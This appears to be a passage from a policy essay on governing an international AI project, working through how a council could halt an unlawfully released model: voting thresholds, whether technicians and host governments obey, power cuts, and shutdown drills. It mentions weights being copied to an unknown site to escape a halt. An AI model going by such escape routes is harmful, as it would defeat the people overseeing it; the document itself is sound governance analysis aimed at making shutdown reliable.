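| Order a halt | Court, by final judgment | Three years from the request for von der Leyen's messages to the ruling |
| Carry out the halt | Host government | One evening for Egypt's seizure of the canal company |
| Carry out the halt | Members withholding money | More than a year at the UN, without stopping its work |

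An emergency council could therefore meet by Wednesday but might be unable to act. Forethought's draft lists enforcement of the project's agreements among the major decisions, which need two-thirds of the votes. If a halt counts as enforcement, the United States could block it alone. Opponents of an unlawful release would then need two-thirds of the votes to stop it, the same share the head would have needed to release the model lawfully.

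Suppose the council does order a halt on Wednesday evening. Technicians at the data centres could switch off the model within minutes if they obeyed. If they took the head's side, the hosts would have to send police or cut the power on Thursday, and backup generators might keep the machines running for another day or two. By then the model would have run for most of a week, long enough for someone to copy the weights to a site the council did not know about. Audits and final judgments could establish who was responsible and award damages, but they would come months or years later, too late to stop the release.

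Every other step depends on someone carrying out the halt. Several groups could notice a public release, and a council or a court could order it to stop, but any order depends on the few people who can physically switch off the machines. An expired treaty or an empty bank account would not turn off a data centre either. If the technicians and the host governments side with the head, or if the head no longer needs technicians, the earlier steps produce only a record of the breach.

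The treaty could make this step easier by settling it in advance. Technicians would have standing orders to run no model without the council's signed approval. If an inspector certified that the approval was missing, the technicians would have to return to the previous version, and if they refused, the hosts would have to cut the power. The head would then need two-thirds of the votes to restart the model. If the inspector made a mistake, customers would lose only the newest version for a few days. Members could also rehearse the shutdown twice a year at every site, without warning the head, and time it.
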